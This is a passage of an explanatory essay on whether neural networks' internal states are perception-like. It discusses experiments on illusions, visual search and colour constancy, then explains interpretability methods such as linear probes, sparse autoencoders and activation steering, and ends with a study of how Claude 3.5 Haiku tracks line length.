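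A standard network shown a single image has neither the tiring nor the noise that could make it alternate. There seem to be no tests of binocular rivalry in vision transformers or vision-language models. The closest is probably *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2024), which used 29 pictures that people can see in two ways and varied their brightness, tint and orientation. Most of the twelve models strongly preferred one reading and kept to it when the picture changed. Rewording the question influenced them more than altering the image did. The answers therefore look more like a choice of likely description than like rivalry, although a model's image encoder could still represent both readings.

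People quickly find one red dot among green ones, and adding more green dots hardly slows them. This effect is called **pop-out**, and pigeons show it too. Bria Long and colleagues scrambled pictures of animals and artefacts into textures that nobody could identify. People still found an animal texture faster among artefact textures than among other animal textures, though they could hardly have been using the concept of an animal to do so.

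Burden and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, gave vision-language models search displays that varied colour, size and lighting. Models have no reaction time in the human sense, so the telling measure is how well they perform as items are added to the display. Like people, advanced models had little trouble with extra items when the target differed in colour or size alone, but struggled when only a combination of features distinguished it. The models also seemed to use the direction of the light, as people do when they see shaded discs as bumps or dents. Their success with single features is not very surprising, since a transformer processes all its patches at once. Their difficulty with combinations is the more interesting similarity, because nobody designed the models to have it.

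When separate edges line up, people see a faint border, called an illusory contour, across the gap between them. Cells in the early visual areas of a monkey's cortex respond to these contours even when the animal is anaesthetised, so the response requires little thought.

In *Challenging deep learning models with image distortion based on the abutting grating illusion*, Fan and Zeng (2023) drew digits and silhouettes whose only outline was where two sets of parallel lines met out of step. They tested 109 pretrained networks and others trained from scratch. The task was hard even for the best networks of the time. The networks that did better had units in their early layers that were sensitive to the ends of lines, and neuroscientists use the same sensitivity to explain why animals see these outlines.

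Vision-language models pose a further difficulty because their training data includes discussions of illusions. In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), Tomer Ullman showed them pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain no illusion, such as circles that look different in size and really are. Many models described these as illusions anyway. A model that makes this mistake may give the human answer to a real illusion because it recognises the picture. Models from 2026 may no longer make the mistake, but anyone testing them still needs Ullman's control. Illusion-like errors can also occur without images, as when misleading strings distort a language model's estimate of its position in a line of text.

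### A room with changing light

Colour constancy, which is not among Block's four signs, has been studied in networks under unusually tight control. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) used computer-generated images, each showing one object floating in a plain room with a lamp in the ceiling and six coloured patches on the back wall. There were 2,115 object shapes and 1,600 surface colours. The colours came from the Munsell chips, a standard set of samples spaced so that neighbours look about equally different. The training and validation images used 278 natural illuminations (279 according to the methods section). The networks received the simulated responses of the three types of cone in the human eye instead of ordinary pixel colours.

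The network had to identify the object's chip among the 1,600. It could not do this well by matching the light that reached it, because a change in illumination often shifted the colour signal by more than the distance between neighbouring chips.

The main network, DeepCC, was small, with three convolutional layers and two more layers that each took in the whole image. It chose the right chip for 76 per cent of images with new shapes and illuminations. Guessing would have scored about 0.06 per cent.

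Flachot and colleagues then tested it under four further illuminations, equally far from neutral. The yellow and the blue lay along the range of natural daylight, and the green and the red lay across it. They measured constancy with an index:

constancy = 1 − error ÷ shift

The error is the distance in colour space between the chosen chip and the correct one. The shift is how far the illumination moved the colour of the correct chip. If the shift is 10 units and the error is 4, the index is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. The index is 1 for a perfect answer and about 0 for a network that does not correct for the illumination.

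The index averaged 0.86 under yellow light and 0.64 under red. People also seem to compensate better for changes between blue and yellow, which they notice less than changes between red and green. The network probably shows this pattern because its training illuminations varied mostly between blue and yellow, and the same may be true of people. An identical network trained only under standard daylight failed almost completely under the four lights, so the ability came from training under many kinds of light.

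The next tests changed the room. In one, the experimenters removed the six patches. In another, they gave the patches the colours they would have had in neutral light. In the last, they cut out the object and pasted it into a room lit by neutral light, so that its surroundings gave no clue to the light that had fallen on it. The table gives median results for DeepCC and for ResNet-50, a much larger network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output.

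| Scene | DeepCC: right chip | DeepCC: constancy | ResNet-50: right chip | ResNet-50: constancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Patches removed | 40% | 0.6 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Patches in wrong colours | 25% | 0.23 | 87.5% | 1.0 |
| Wrong background | 0% | −0.46 | 0% | −0.32 |

DeepCC used the patches, mainly the coloured ones. Hiding the red patch lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, while hiding the white one had almost no effect. Ten copies of DeepCC, trained in the same way from different starting points, varied widely in how much they relied on the patches. Without them, one copy lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy and another about 60 per cent. ResNet-50 barely needed the patches. But with the wrong background, every network mistook the tint of the light for the colour of the object. The picture contained no usable clue, so a person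 would have done no better.

### Does the network have a background?

If the object is the sheet of paper, DeepCC identifies its colour using the walls and the patches, although its task is to identify only the sheet's colour. In one respect this matches Merleau-Ponty's description, since features of the situation affect the colour attributed to the sheet without being the topic. The wrong-background test shows this, because accuracy collapsed even though the light from the object stayed the same. Searle's version also fits, up to a point, because the network has a capacity, stored in its weights, that is never made explicit in its output.

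DeepCC lacks other parts of the idea. People can shift their attention from the sheet to the lamp, but DeepCC has one fixed task, so the difference between attending to something and merely being influenced by it doesn't clearly apply. DeepCC also has no readiness to move, and it achieves constancy without the felt pull towards better lighting that Kelly describes. So a system can achieve constancy without a felt norm, although human constancy might need one.

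The half-shaded sheet is also harder than anything in the test. DeepCC gives one colour for the whole object under a single lamp, whereas the woman at the desk sees one white under two strengths of light, and sees the edge between them. DeepCC may be able to do some of this. Its median error was 0 units, against 2.9 for a standard method that knows the lamp's exact colour and uses it to correct the whole image. Flachot and colleagues think the network allows for differences in light from place to place, such as light reflected off the walls. But the output "white" is only the label that the woman could have sent by email. Showing that the network has something like her view would require finding a state that keeps the shading as well as the whiteness.

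DeepCC therefore has a background only in a thin sense, thinner than Heidegger, Searle or Merleau-Ponty had in mind.

### The same answer from different codes

Flachot and colleagues also examined how the networks arranged colours internally. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for every pair of 330 chips and reduced the result to three dimensions. They then rotated and scaled this map to fit the Munsell system as closely as possible. In DeepCC, the fit rose from 63 per cent of the variance in the first layer to 91 per cent in the fourth, where the colours formed a hue circle with lightness as a separate dimension. Nothing in training had rewarded this arrangement, because the network was penalised equally for choosing any wrong chip, however close its colour was to the correct one.

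The four other networks, two of them ResNets, classified the colours better than DeepCC, but none of their layers fitted the Munsell system by more than 53 per cent. A small ResNet spread the colours over more than three dimensions in its last layer. It had fewer connections than DeepCC, so size does not explain the difference.

DeepCC's fourth layer comes close to meeting Block's third condition, since relations among its states mirror relations among colours as people see them. It is unknown whether the layer meets the second. The fit drops in the next layer, probably because the network has to output a category. Nobody gradually altered the fourth-layer activations to see whether the chosen colour would also change gradually. The ResNets might also be iconic in some other way, since a poor fit to a map of human colour vision does not rule out a graded code with more dimensions.

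Two systems can therefore agree about an object's colour under changing light even if only one of them arranges colours much as people do. Similar behaviour is good evidence that a system is sensitive to some property, especially if the experimenter has removed the other clues. It can also rule out explanations, as the test with the wrong background ruled out the idea that DeepCC identifies colour from the object alone. But it can't by itself show the format of the state that produced the answer. In animals, Block can use shared ancestry and recordings from nerve cells to connect a sign with a mechanism, but in a network researchers have to make that connection by examining its internal workings.

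### Are these networks models of human vision?

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that vision scientists have been far too impressed by similarities between networks and human vision. Networks are usually defended as models of human vision because they classify photographs well, predict many human errors and predict brain activity better than rival models. Bowers and colleagues respond that these predictions may succeed for the wrong reasons. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Experimenters have to vary the two separately to find out which one a network uses. The paper argues that when experiments do vary one factor at a time, networks account for almost none of the findings of psychology.

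Felix Wichmann, who worked on the colour study, replied with Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos in *Neither Hype nor Gloom Do DNNs Justice* (2023). They point out that networks change quickly and that their current limitations are often soon overcome. They also hold that a good model should both predict and explain, and that researchers should not neglect either aim.

They were right about the pace of progress on texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed that common networks, given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, tended to answer "elephant". By 2023, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters chose the shape in 87 per cent of such cases, compared with 96 per cent for people. In the search experiments, vision-language models also partly reproduced a result from psychology. The evidence so far on illusory contours still supports Bowers.

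The complaint about method still applies despite these improvements, because a higher score for shape does not show how the network represents shape. The colour study is the sort of work Bowers and colleagues ask for, since it changed one cue at a time, and it found that networks with similar scores relied on different cues. However, it calls DeepCC's constancy better than human without having tested people on the floating objects. The human figures come from other experiments, in which people looked at other scenes.

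In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) argue that networks that recognise objects remain largely dependent on the present input. Human vision is partly free of it, because it sorts a scene into objects and keeps track of them. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, for example, a person expects it to come out at the other end. On Beck's criterion, a network's dependence on the input makes its states more perception-like, even though it makes the network as a whole less like a person who sees.

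The description still fits a network that labels single photographs, but it no longer fits every network for video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to predict missing parts of videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a clip in which an object disappears while it is hidden. Its predictions were less accurate on the impossible clips, much as babies look longer at such scenes. So the network had learned to predict that hidden objects persist.

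It is less clear that this makes the network independent of its input, because it is still processing the earlier frames, in which the ball was visible, when the ball is behind the sofa. A person watching no longer receives the light from those earlier moments. A better test would use a system that discards old frames and keeps only a compressed record of them, as some networks for tracking objects in video now do. Researchers could then check whether the record still contains the ball's position after the system has discarded the last frame showing the ball.

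## How activations are read and altered, and what each method can show

A researcher has to examine a network's activations to check whether it still represents a ball hidden behind a sofa. A single layer may compute thousands of numbers for each frame, and nothing marks which of them concern the ball. The main methods for finding out are linear probes, comparisons of distances, sparse dictionaries and interventions. Each works only if representations have a certain form, so researchers can easily mistake a property of the method for a property of the network.

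### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read one chosen property from a layer's activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. To read whether the sheet in a photograph is white, she collects the activation *a* for each of many photographs, together with the right answer. She then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*)

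comes out near 1 for white sheets and near 0 for others. Here *w*·*a* is a weighted sum like those that the network's own units compute, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In a layer with two units, let *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = −1. The activation (3, 1) gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe's answer is "white". The activation (1, 2) gives −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12, so the answer is "not white".

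Such a probe assumes that a flat boundary separates the activations for white sheets from the rest. Researchers deliberately keep probes simple. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a very complex probe could do most of the computation itself, so its success would show only that the activations still contained the information.

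The probe's output is true or false, like a judgement, because the probe is designed to give yes-or-no outputs. The same kind of probe, applied to the height of a mercury column, could classify a room as warmer than 20 degrees or not, although the column makes no judgement. The success of a yes-or-no probe therefore cannot show that a state is judgement-like, even if the probe separates true statements from false ones. A state might represent whiteness without attributing it to anything. Williams and colleagues note that it is an open question whether and how networks build representations of whole facts from representations of objects and properties.

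A regression probe, which outputs a number, can make separate labels look like a scale. For example, a network might have one unit each for dark, medium and bright paper, with exactly one active at a time. A probe with the weights 1, 2 and 3 would turn these three labels into a brightness scale that the network doesn't have.

### Information that nothing uses

A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Li and colleagues give a simple case in which one part of a layer carries information about the world, but the later layers depend only on the other part. In the two-unit example, the second unit might follow the brightness of the sheet perfectly while the output depends on the first unit alone. A probe with *w* = (0, 1) would then read the brightness without error, yet changing the second unit would not change the output.

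A linear probe on a layer with 4,000 units has so many adjustable weights, one for each unit, that some weighted combination of the activations may well match a simple property that the network never uses.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's success is due to the probe. If the real task is to read a word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary class, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The network had no reason to represent these classes, so a probe that learns them must be memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

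selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on arbitrary classes has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 95 and 60 has a selectivity of 35, so it is better evidence about the network even though it is less accurate on parts of speech.

Researchers can also apply the probe to a network with random weights, or directly to the input. If an equally simple probe can read the property from the input, then finding it in a later layer doesn't show that the network computed it. Li and colleagues note that simple linear methods can extract relations between countries and capitals from counts of which words occur together, so more work is needed to show that language models compute their maps of the world. In a photograph of a sheet of paper, the pixels give the brightness of each point but not the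 colour of the paper, since shaded white paper can send the same light to the camera as well-lit grey paper. If a probe can read the paper's colour from a deep layer but not from the pixels, then the network has computed it.

These controls can show that training made the information easy to read, but not that any later layer uses it.

### Comparing distances

Similarity analysis compares two systems without choosing a property in advance. A researcher presents both with the same items and measures the distance between the two states for every pair of items. She then checks whether the pairs that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other:

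*r* = corr(*D*_A, *D*_B)

*D*_A and *D*_B are the two lists of distances, and *r* is 1 if they rise and fall in step. For example, people might rate the difference between white and grey paper as 2, between grey and black as 2, and between white and black as 4. If a network's activations for white, grey and black are (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8), the distances are 5, 5 and 10, and *r* is 1. If grey and black swap activations, the distances become 10, 5 and 5, and *r* falls to −0.5. The two systems need not have anything else in common, so researchers can compare networks with brains or with people's ratings.

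Using the method means assuming that the distances between states are what matter in a representation, and that the researcher has chosen the right measure of distance. The choice of measure can decide the result. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew another through the model's output probabilities and compared distances on the two. For ages, the correlation was 0.36 when they measured distances between activations in a straight line and 0.999 when they measured along the curve. For weekdays, it was 0.89 in a straight line and 0.99 along the curve.

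The near-perfect figures are less impressive than they look, because distances along any two curves will grow with the age gap if both curves pass through the ages in order and in roughly even steps. But the same activations can clearly seem to match or not, depending on how one measures.

Even a perfect match shows only that the states are arranged similarly. For instance, nobody knows whether the next layer of the colour-constancy network depended on the human-like arrangement of colours. A match is also weak evidence of perception, since models trained on text show a modest match for colour words.

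### Sparse dictionaries

With probes, researchers find only the properties they look for. A sparse dictionary is a set of directions that a program learns from the activations themselves, without labels. The program, called a sparse autoencoder, tries to rebuild each activation from a few directions in the dictionary:

*a* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a direction of length 1, and each *z* is a strength that cannot be negative. Training reduces the sum of the squared reconstruction error and a penalty, λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ), which pushes most strengths to zero. For example, a dictionary with the directions *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as either 3*d*₁ + 4*d*₂ or 5*d*₃. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for 5*d*₃, which has a single active feature.

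The method relies on the hypothesis that activations are sums of a few directions, so it can split a continuous quantity into separate features. Suppose that as paper gets brighter, the activation moves along an arc from (5, 0) through (3, 4) to (0, 5). The dictionary represents the start with *d*₁, the middle with *d*₃ and the end with *d*₂. Someone who inspects the features one at a time will find detectors for dark, medium and bright paper, which look like three concepts.

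In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies continuously. Ideally, a small fixed group of directions would span the whole manifold, and their strengths would change smoothly along it. The five dictionary designs they tested instead used many partly redundant features, most of them active on only a stretch of the manifold. When the quantity was the calendar year, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active at ten-year intervals, while others responded to the decade.

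Goodfire is a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and many of the researchers behind the two studies of Llama work there. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives another example, a region of activation space where words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". A dictionary splits the region into features with automatic labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and the word "correlation". It would be hard to guess from these labels that the region concerns rhyme.

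Even when features are straight directions, dictionaries often fail to find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, the dictionaries accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

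They also trained dictionaries on two real language models and compared them with versions in which some parts were kept at or close to their random starting values. The part-random versions scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be interpreted, against 0.90 for normal dictionaries, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. In one version the directions could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, so it could have done some real learning. Even so, high scores on these tests are poor evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

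*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that two training runs of the same dictionary from different random starts shared only about 30 per cent of their features. It also cites work in which probes built on dictionary features did worse than ordinary linear probes. Bhalla and colleagues reply that there are many equally good ways to divide a curve, so two runs may do it differently without either being wrong. This may explain part of the instability, but it cannot explain the failures on artificial activations, which contained no curves.

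Larger dictionaries also split features into finer ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition, since biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. This is a reasonable response to the problem of choosing a level of detail, but it doesn't help much with unstable features, which may not reappear when the analysis is repeated, as an organ does when a second anatomist looks for it.

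### Changing the activations

In an intervention, researchers change activations and observe how the output changes. Unlike the other methods, this can show whether a state affects the output. Researchers use three main kinds of intervention.

**Removing a subspace.** To remove what lies along a direction *v* of length 1, one subtracts that part of the activation:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a*·*v*)*v*

If *a* = (5, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *a*·*v* = 3, and subtracting 3*v* = (1.8, 2.4) from *a* leaves *a*′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along *v*. If the network then does worse at judging the colour of paper, it probably relied on something in that direction. The method works only if the representation lies in a flat part of activation space and the network has no second copy elsewhere. It can also remove too much. In one version, a program removes direction after direction until no linear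 probe can read the property. Williams and colleagues report an argument by Harding that this cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that varies with it. If most of the white sheets in the photographs were also large, the network might do worse because it lost information about size.

**Swapping activations between inputs.** Here a researcher runs the network on input *x*_A, saves the activation at some layer, and puts it in place of the activation for *x*_B:

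output = *F*(*x*_B, with *h*(*x*_B) replaced by *h*(*x*_A))

Suppose a question whose answer is "Wednesday" produces the activation (0, 1), and one whose answer is "Friday" produces (1, 0). If replacing (0, 1) with (1, 0) makes the model answer "Friday" to the first question, this activation determines the answer. Swapping a whole activation makes few assumptions about the form of the representation, but it replaces all the information the layer holds about the input. Finding out which part matters requires swapping a single direction or subspace, which takes a hypothesis about where the information lies.

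**Adding a direction.** This is also called steering. A common recipe takes the average activation for one group of inputs, subtracts the average for another, and adds a multiple of the difference *s*:

*a*′ = *a* + α*s*

If the averages for positive and negative film reviews are (4, 1) and (2, 0), then *s* = (2, 1). With α = 0.5, the activation (3, 3) becomes (4, 3.5). This assumes that the same step has the same meaning from any starting activation.

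In a well-known early intervention from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues overwrote the activation of a single unit. They had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that this unit's activation showed whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when they held the activation at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Li and colleagues therefore count the unit as a causal model of the reviewer's mood, but an incomplete one, since mood alone doesn't determine the next character. They add that a later paper questioned the unit's role in prediction, but its results were unclear.

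Altering a network's activations gives only partial evidence that the network uses the information that can be read from them, because the alteration can put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. A change in the output then shows how later layers respond to that state, which may differ from what they normally do.

Interventions can test the marks of judgement and perception more directly than the other methods. If a small change in a state produces a small change in what the network takes to be in the scene, the state meets Block's second condition for iconic format. If changing a state from "white" to "blue" also changed the network's conclusion about which sheet was missing, the state would be working as a premise.

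### Straight directions or curved manifolds

Adding a direction moves an activation in a straight line, and researchers disagree about whether this suits the way networks represent things. Goodfire's main example of the problem is a network trained on mountain car, a simulation in which a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. The network receives a picture and an action, such as accelerating to the left, and predicts the next picture. Its first part reduces each picture to 64 numbers, and as the car moves through the valley, these activations follow a curve. Goodfire compared two ways of moving the car by changing only the activations. The straight path between the activations *h*₀ and *h*₁ is

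*h*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t h*₁

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. For the curved path, one gives each point on the curve a coordinate *u*, moves evenly from *u*₀ to *u*₁, and looks up the activation for each coordinate on the way.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe a 20-step path from a position in the valley to one up the right-hand slope. When the path follows the curve, the predicted pictures show the car driving smoothly up the hill. When the path is straight, the car blurs or seems to be in several places, then jumps to its destination. Goodfire reports that some straight paths happen to cross another part of the curve, and the car then appears at the position for that part. The curve also almost closes on itself, because the activations for the left wall and the goal lie near each other even though those positions are at opposite ends of the valley.

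The days of the week show why this happens. In Llama they lie roughly on a circle. If they were evenly spaced, the midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Tuesday would be 90 per cent of the radius from the centre, but the midpoint from Monday to Thursday would be only 22 per cent, far from every day. According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, straight paths can lead the model to predict words that are not days. Across the four tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that outputs on straight paths strayed about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on curved paths.

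They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce the normal sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than straight lines did, though the fit for ages was only moderate. They searched within a subspace they had used to fit the curve, so the check was not entirely independent.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure in a language model that predicts numbers with a bell-shaped spread around an average. Steering the model in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 makes the spread much too wide when the average reaches 500. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the advantage of curved steering in artificial data grows as the manifold becomes more curved.

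A circle lies in a flat plane, so two straight directions can still describe every day on it if their strengths are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Goodfire accepts that some definitions of "linear" allow for curves. The evidence does count against the narrower claim that each quantity has one direction and that distance along it gives the amount. It is weaker support for the claim that curved manifolds are everywhere, because researchers chose these examples for their continuous structure. Bhalla and colleagues admit it is still unknown whether real representations meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

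The shape of a representation, straight or curved, does not settle whether it is perception-like. A mercury column is straight and iconic, and a curve can be graded in more than one way. At points between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday curve, the model divides its output between the two days, so the gradation looks like a degree of confidence. On the mountain-car curve, a point between two positions produces an output showing the car at a position in between, so the gradation is in the thing represented. The network also computes the mountain-car state from the current picture, which ties it to the present input. That state therefore has a better claim to be perception-like than the weekday state, although the effect of viewpoint can't be tested because the camera is fixed. Whether a curve is perception-like is also an open question for a language model that works without pictures and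 uses a curve to track how many characters it has written in a line.

### Features that people cannot name

If features are concepts that people share, people should be able to say what they are. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this on six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, trained on large collections of images for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone.

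The researchers extracted features with sparse dictionaries and chose those that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 images. For each feature, participants saw an artificial picture and nine photographs that activated it strongly, along with heat maps showing where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance, and agreement measures how similar participants' descriptions of the same feature were.

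| Model | Location score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored worse than ViT-B, the fair comparison because it is about the same size. Performance on visual tasks did not predict the scores. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about them. Features were easier to locate and describe in models where they were active in small, well-defined regions, and in models whose broad similarities matched people's, such as whether a buffalo is more similar to a spider than to grass. Matching people on fine visual differences had no clear effect. These correlations come from only six models and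 could easily change.

Colin and colleagues suggest that some of the features may be "superhuman", meaning useful for the task but hard for people to make sense of. The study tested the participants' concepts, not the network's, so it does not show that such features are nonconceptual. A vision scientist can name a "zero-crossing", but most people lack the concept even though their visual systems register zero-crossings. Similarly, a feature that everyone calls "dog's snout" might be nonconceptual in the network, while a feature nobody can name might still work as a concept there if the network used it in reasoning about many different things.

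People may also fail to name a feature for more ordinary reasons. The feature might be a fragment of a curve that the dictionary has cut up, as with the words beginning with "Hor", or it might be an accident of one training run. Depending on the model, 16 to 50 per cent of features had no match in a second dictionary. This instability does not explain the main result, because the location scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only features with a match.

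People could sometimes locate a feature in a new photograph without describing it well. They had evidently learned to recognise it, and McDowell's critics require this ability to recognise a thing again for having a concept of it. So a feature without a name need not be nonconceptual even for the people who look at it. Determining whether it is nonconceptual for the network would require studying how the network uses it. In a vision-language model, for example, a researcher could change the feature and see whether this affects only the model's description of the current image, or also its answers to questions that require reasoning about other things of the same kind.

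## A perception-like case: how a language model tracks the length of a line

A language model can break lines of text in the right place even though it cannot see the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic worked out how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, and they call the ability perception. Their study follows one representation from the input to the output, so we can compare that representation with most of the marks of judgement and perception.

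### The task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a word that would take the line past a certain number of characters goes on a new line. A model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. But it receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number from a fixed list. The number for "continent" doesn't indicate that the word has nine letters.

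Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the task with the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. The last column of the table shows how long each line would have been with the next word and the space before it.

| Line | Characters | Next word | Length with next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four score and seven years ago our | 34 | fathers | 42 |
| fathers brought forth on this continent, | 40 | a | 42 |
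| a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and | 39 | dedicated | 49 |
| dedicated to the proposition that all | 37 | men | 41 |

The fourth break is the hardest to predict, because "men" would exceed the limit by only one character. The earlier lines show that 40 characters fit and 42 do not, so even a perfect reader could not rule out a limit of 41, which would have left room for "men".

Gurnee and colleagues tested line widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. To do so, it needs the number of characters so far on the line, the line width, the space remaining and the length of the word it is about to write, none of which is stated explicitly in the input.

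### From tokens to a count

The model first represents each token as a list of numbers that contains information about the token's length. Attention heads then add up these lengths. These components compare the current token with earlier ones and copy information from those that match best.

Several attention heads in the first layer use the last newline, the token that starts a new line, as a reference point. One of them attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Since a token averages about four characters, the head's output at first represents roughly 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of range, the line must be at least about 12 tokens long, and the output represents roughly 48 characters. The head also corrects for tokens in its range that are longer or shorter than average.

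One head gives only a crude estimate, but other heads switch over at different points and the model adds their outputs together. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97.

### A curve with ten features

The researchers averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. A sparse dictionary describes the same curve with ten features, each active over one stretch of the line. For example, one covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. Two features are usually active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The features for later parts of the line cover wider stretches.

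Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which track position in a rat's brain. On a straight track, different place cells are active on successive stretches. The widening ranges also resemble how people and animals estimate numbers, with 50 and 52 harder to tell apart than 5 and 7.

The comparison is fair about format, but it is weak evidence of perception. Bhalla and colleagues also compare the pieces of curves they found in Llama to groups of brain cells in which each cell responds to a different value, but those curves represent things like ages and days of the week, which nobody perceives. The features in Haiku seem more orderly than those in Llama, because dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way, though some features split further according to line width.

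### What the linear probe missed

Before finding the curve, the researchers trained linear probes to read the count. A probe on an early layer reached an R² of 0.985, which means that its output accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count. This result is consistent with the model storing the count as a distance along one direction, but does not prove it.

A spiral staircase shows why this doesn't follow. A vertical ruler correctly measures how high a climber has got, but it doesn't measure the climber's movement around the spiral. Similarly, a linear probe can find one direction in which the count increases and miss everything the activations do in the other dimensions.

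Haiku needs the other dimensions to compare the count with the width of the line. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying their numbers pairwise and adding the products, an operation called the inner product. If counts and widths were points on a straight line, the result would just keep growing. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and a count of 60 would give 3,000, with nothing to mark the point at which the line is full. On a circle, the result has a peak. Let the point for a count *i* be

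*u*(*i*) = (cos θ*i*, sin θ*i*)

where θ is the angle per character. The inner product of the points for a count *i* and a width *k* is then

*u*(*i*)·*u*(*k*) = cos(θ(*i* − *k*))

which is largest when *i* = *k*. If the head first rotates the count by 8θ, the peak moves to *k* = *i* + 8. At 2 degrees per character, a count of 42 lies at 84 degrees. A rotation of 16 degrees takes it to 100 degrees, where the width of 50 lies, so the head responds most strongly when eight characters remain.

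The real curve uses more dimensions than a circle because this keeps neighbouring counts further apart. But packing 150 points into six dimensions makes the similarity between activations ripple. As two counts get further apart, their activations become less similar, then opposed, then somewhat similar again. In a simulation, 100 points in six dimensions that attracted their near neighbours and repelled all the others settled into the same rippled shape. So the ripples probably come from packing many points into few dimensions, not from anything special to text or perception. The ripples also complicate the mirroring that Block requires of an iconic format. Distance along the curve mirrors the difference between two counts, but straight-line distance mirrors it only for counts that are close together.

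### Sensing the edge

Each newline token separately records the length of the line before it. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for line widths. The archival edition, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), measures this effect by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the ordinary activations, the similarity between a count and the matching width reaches only about 0.25. After a boundary head transforms them, the similarity is almost 1, and each count matches a width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends to the newline most strongly when the line is nearly full.

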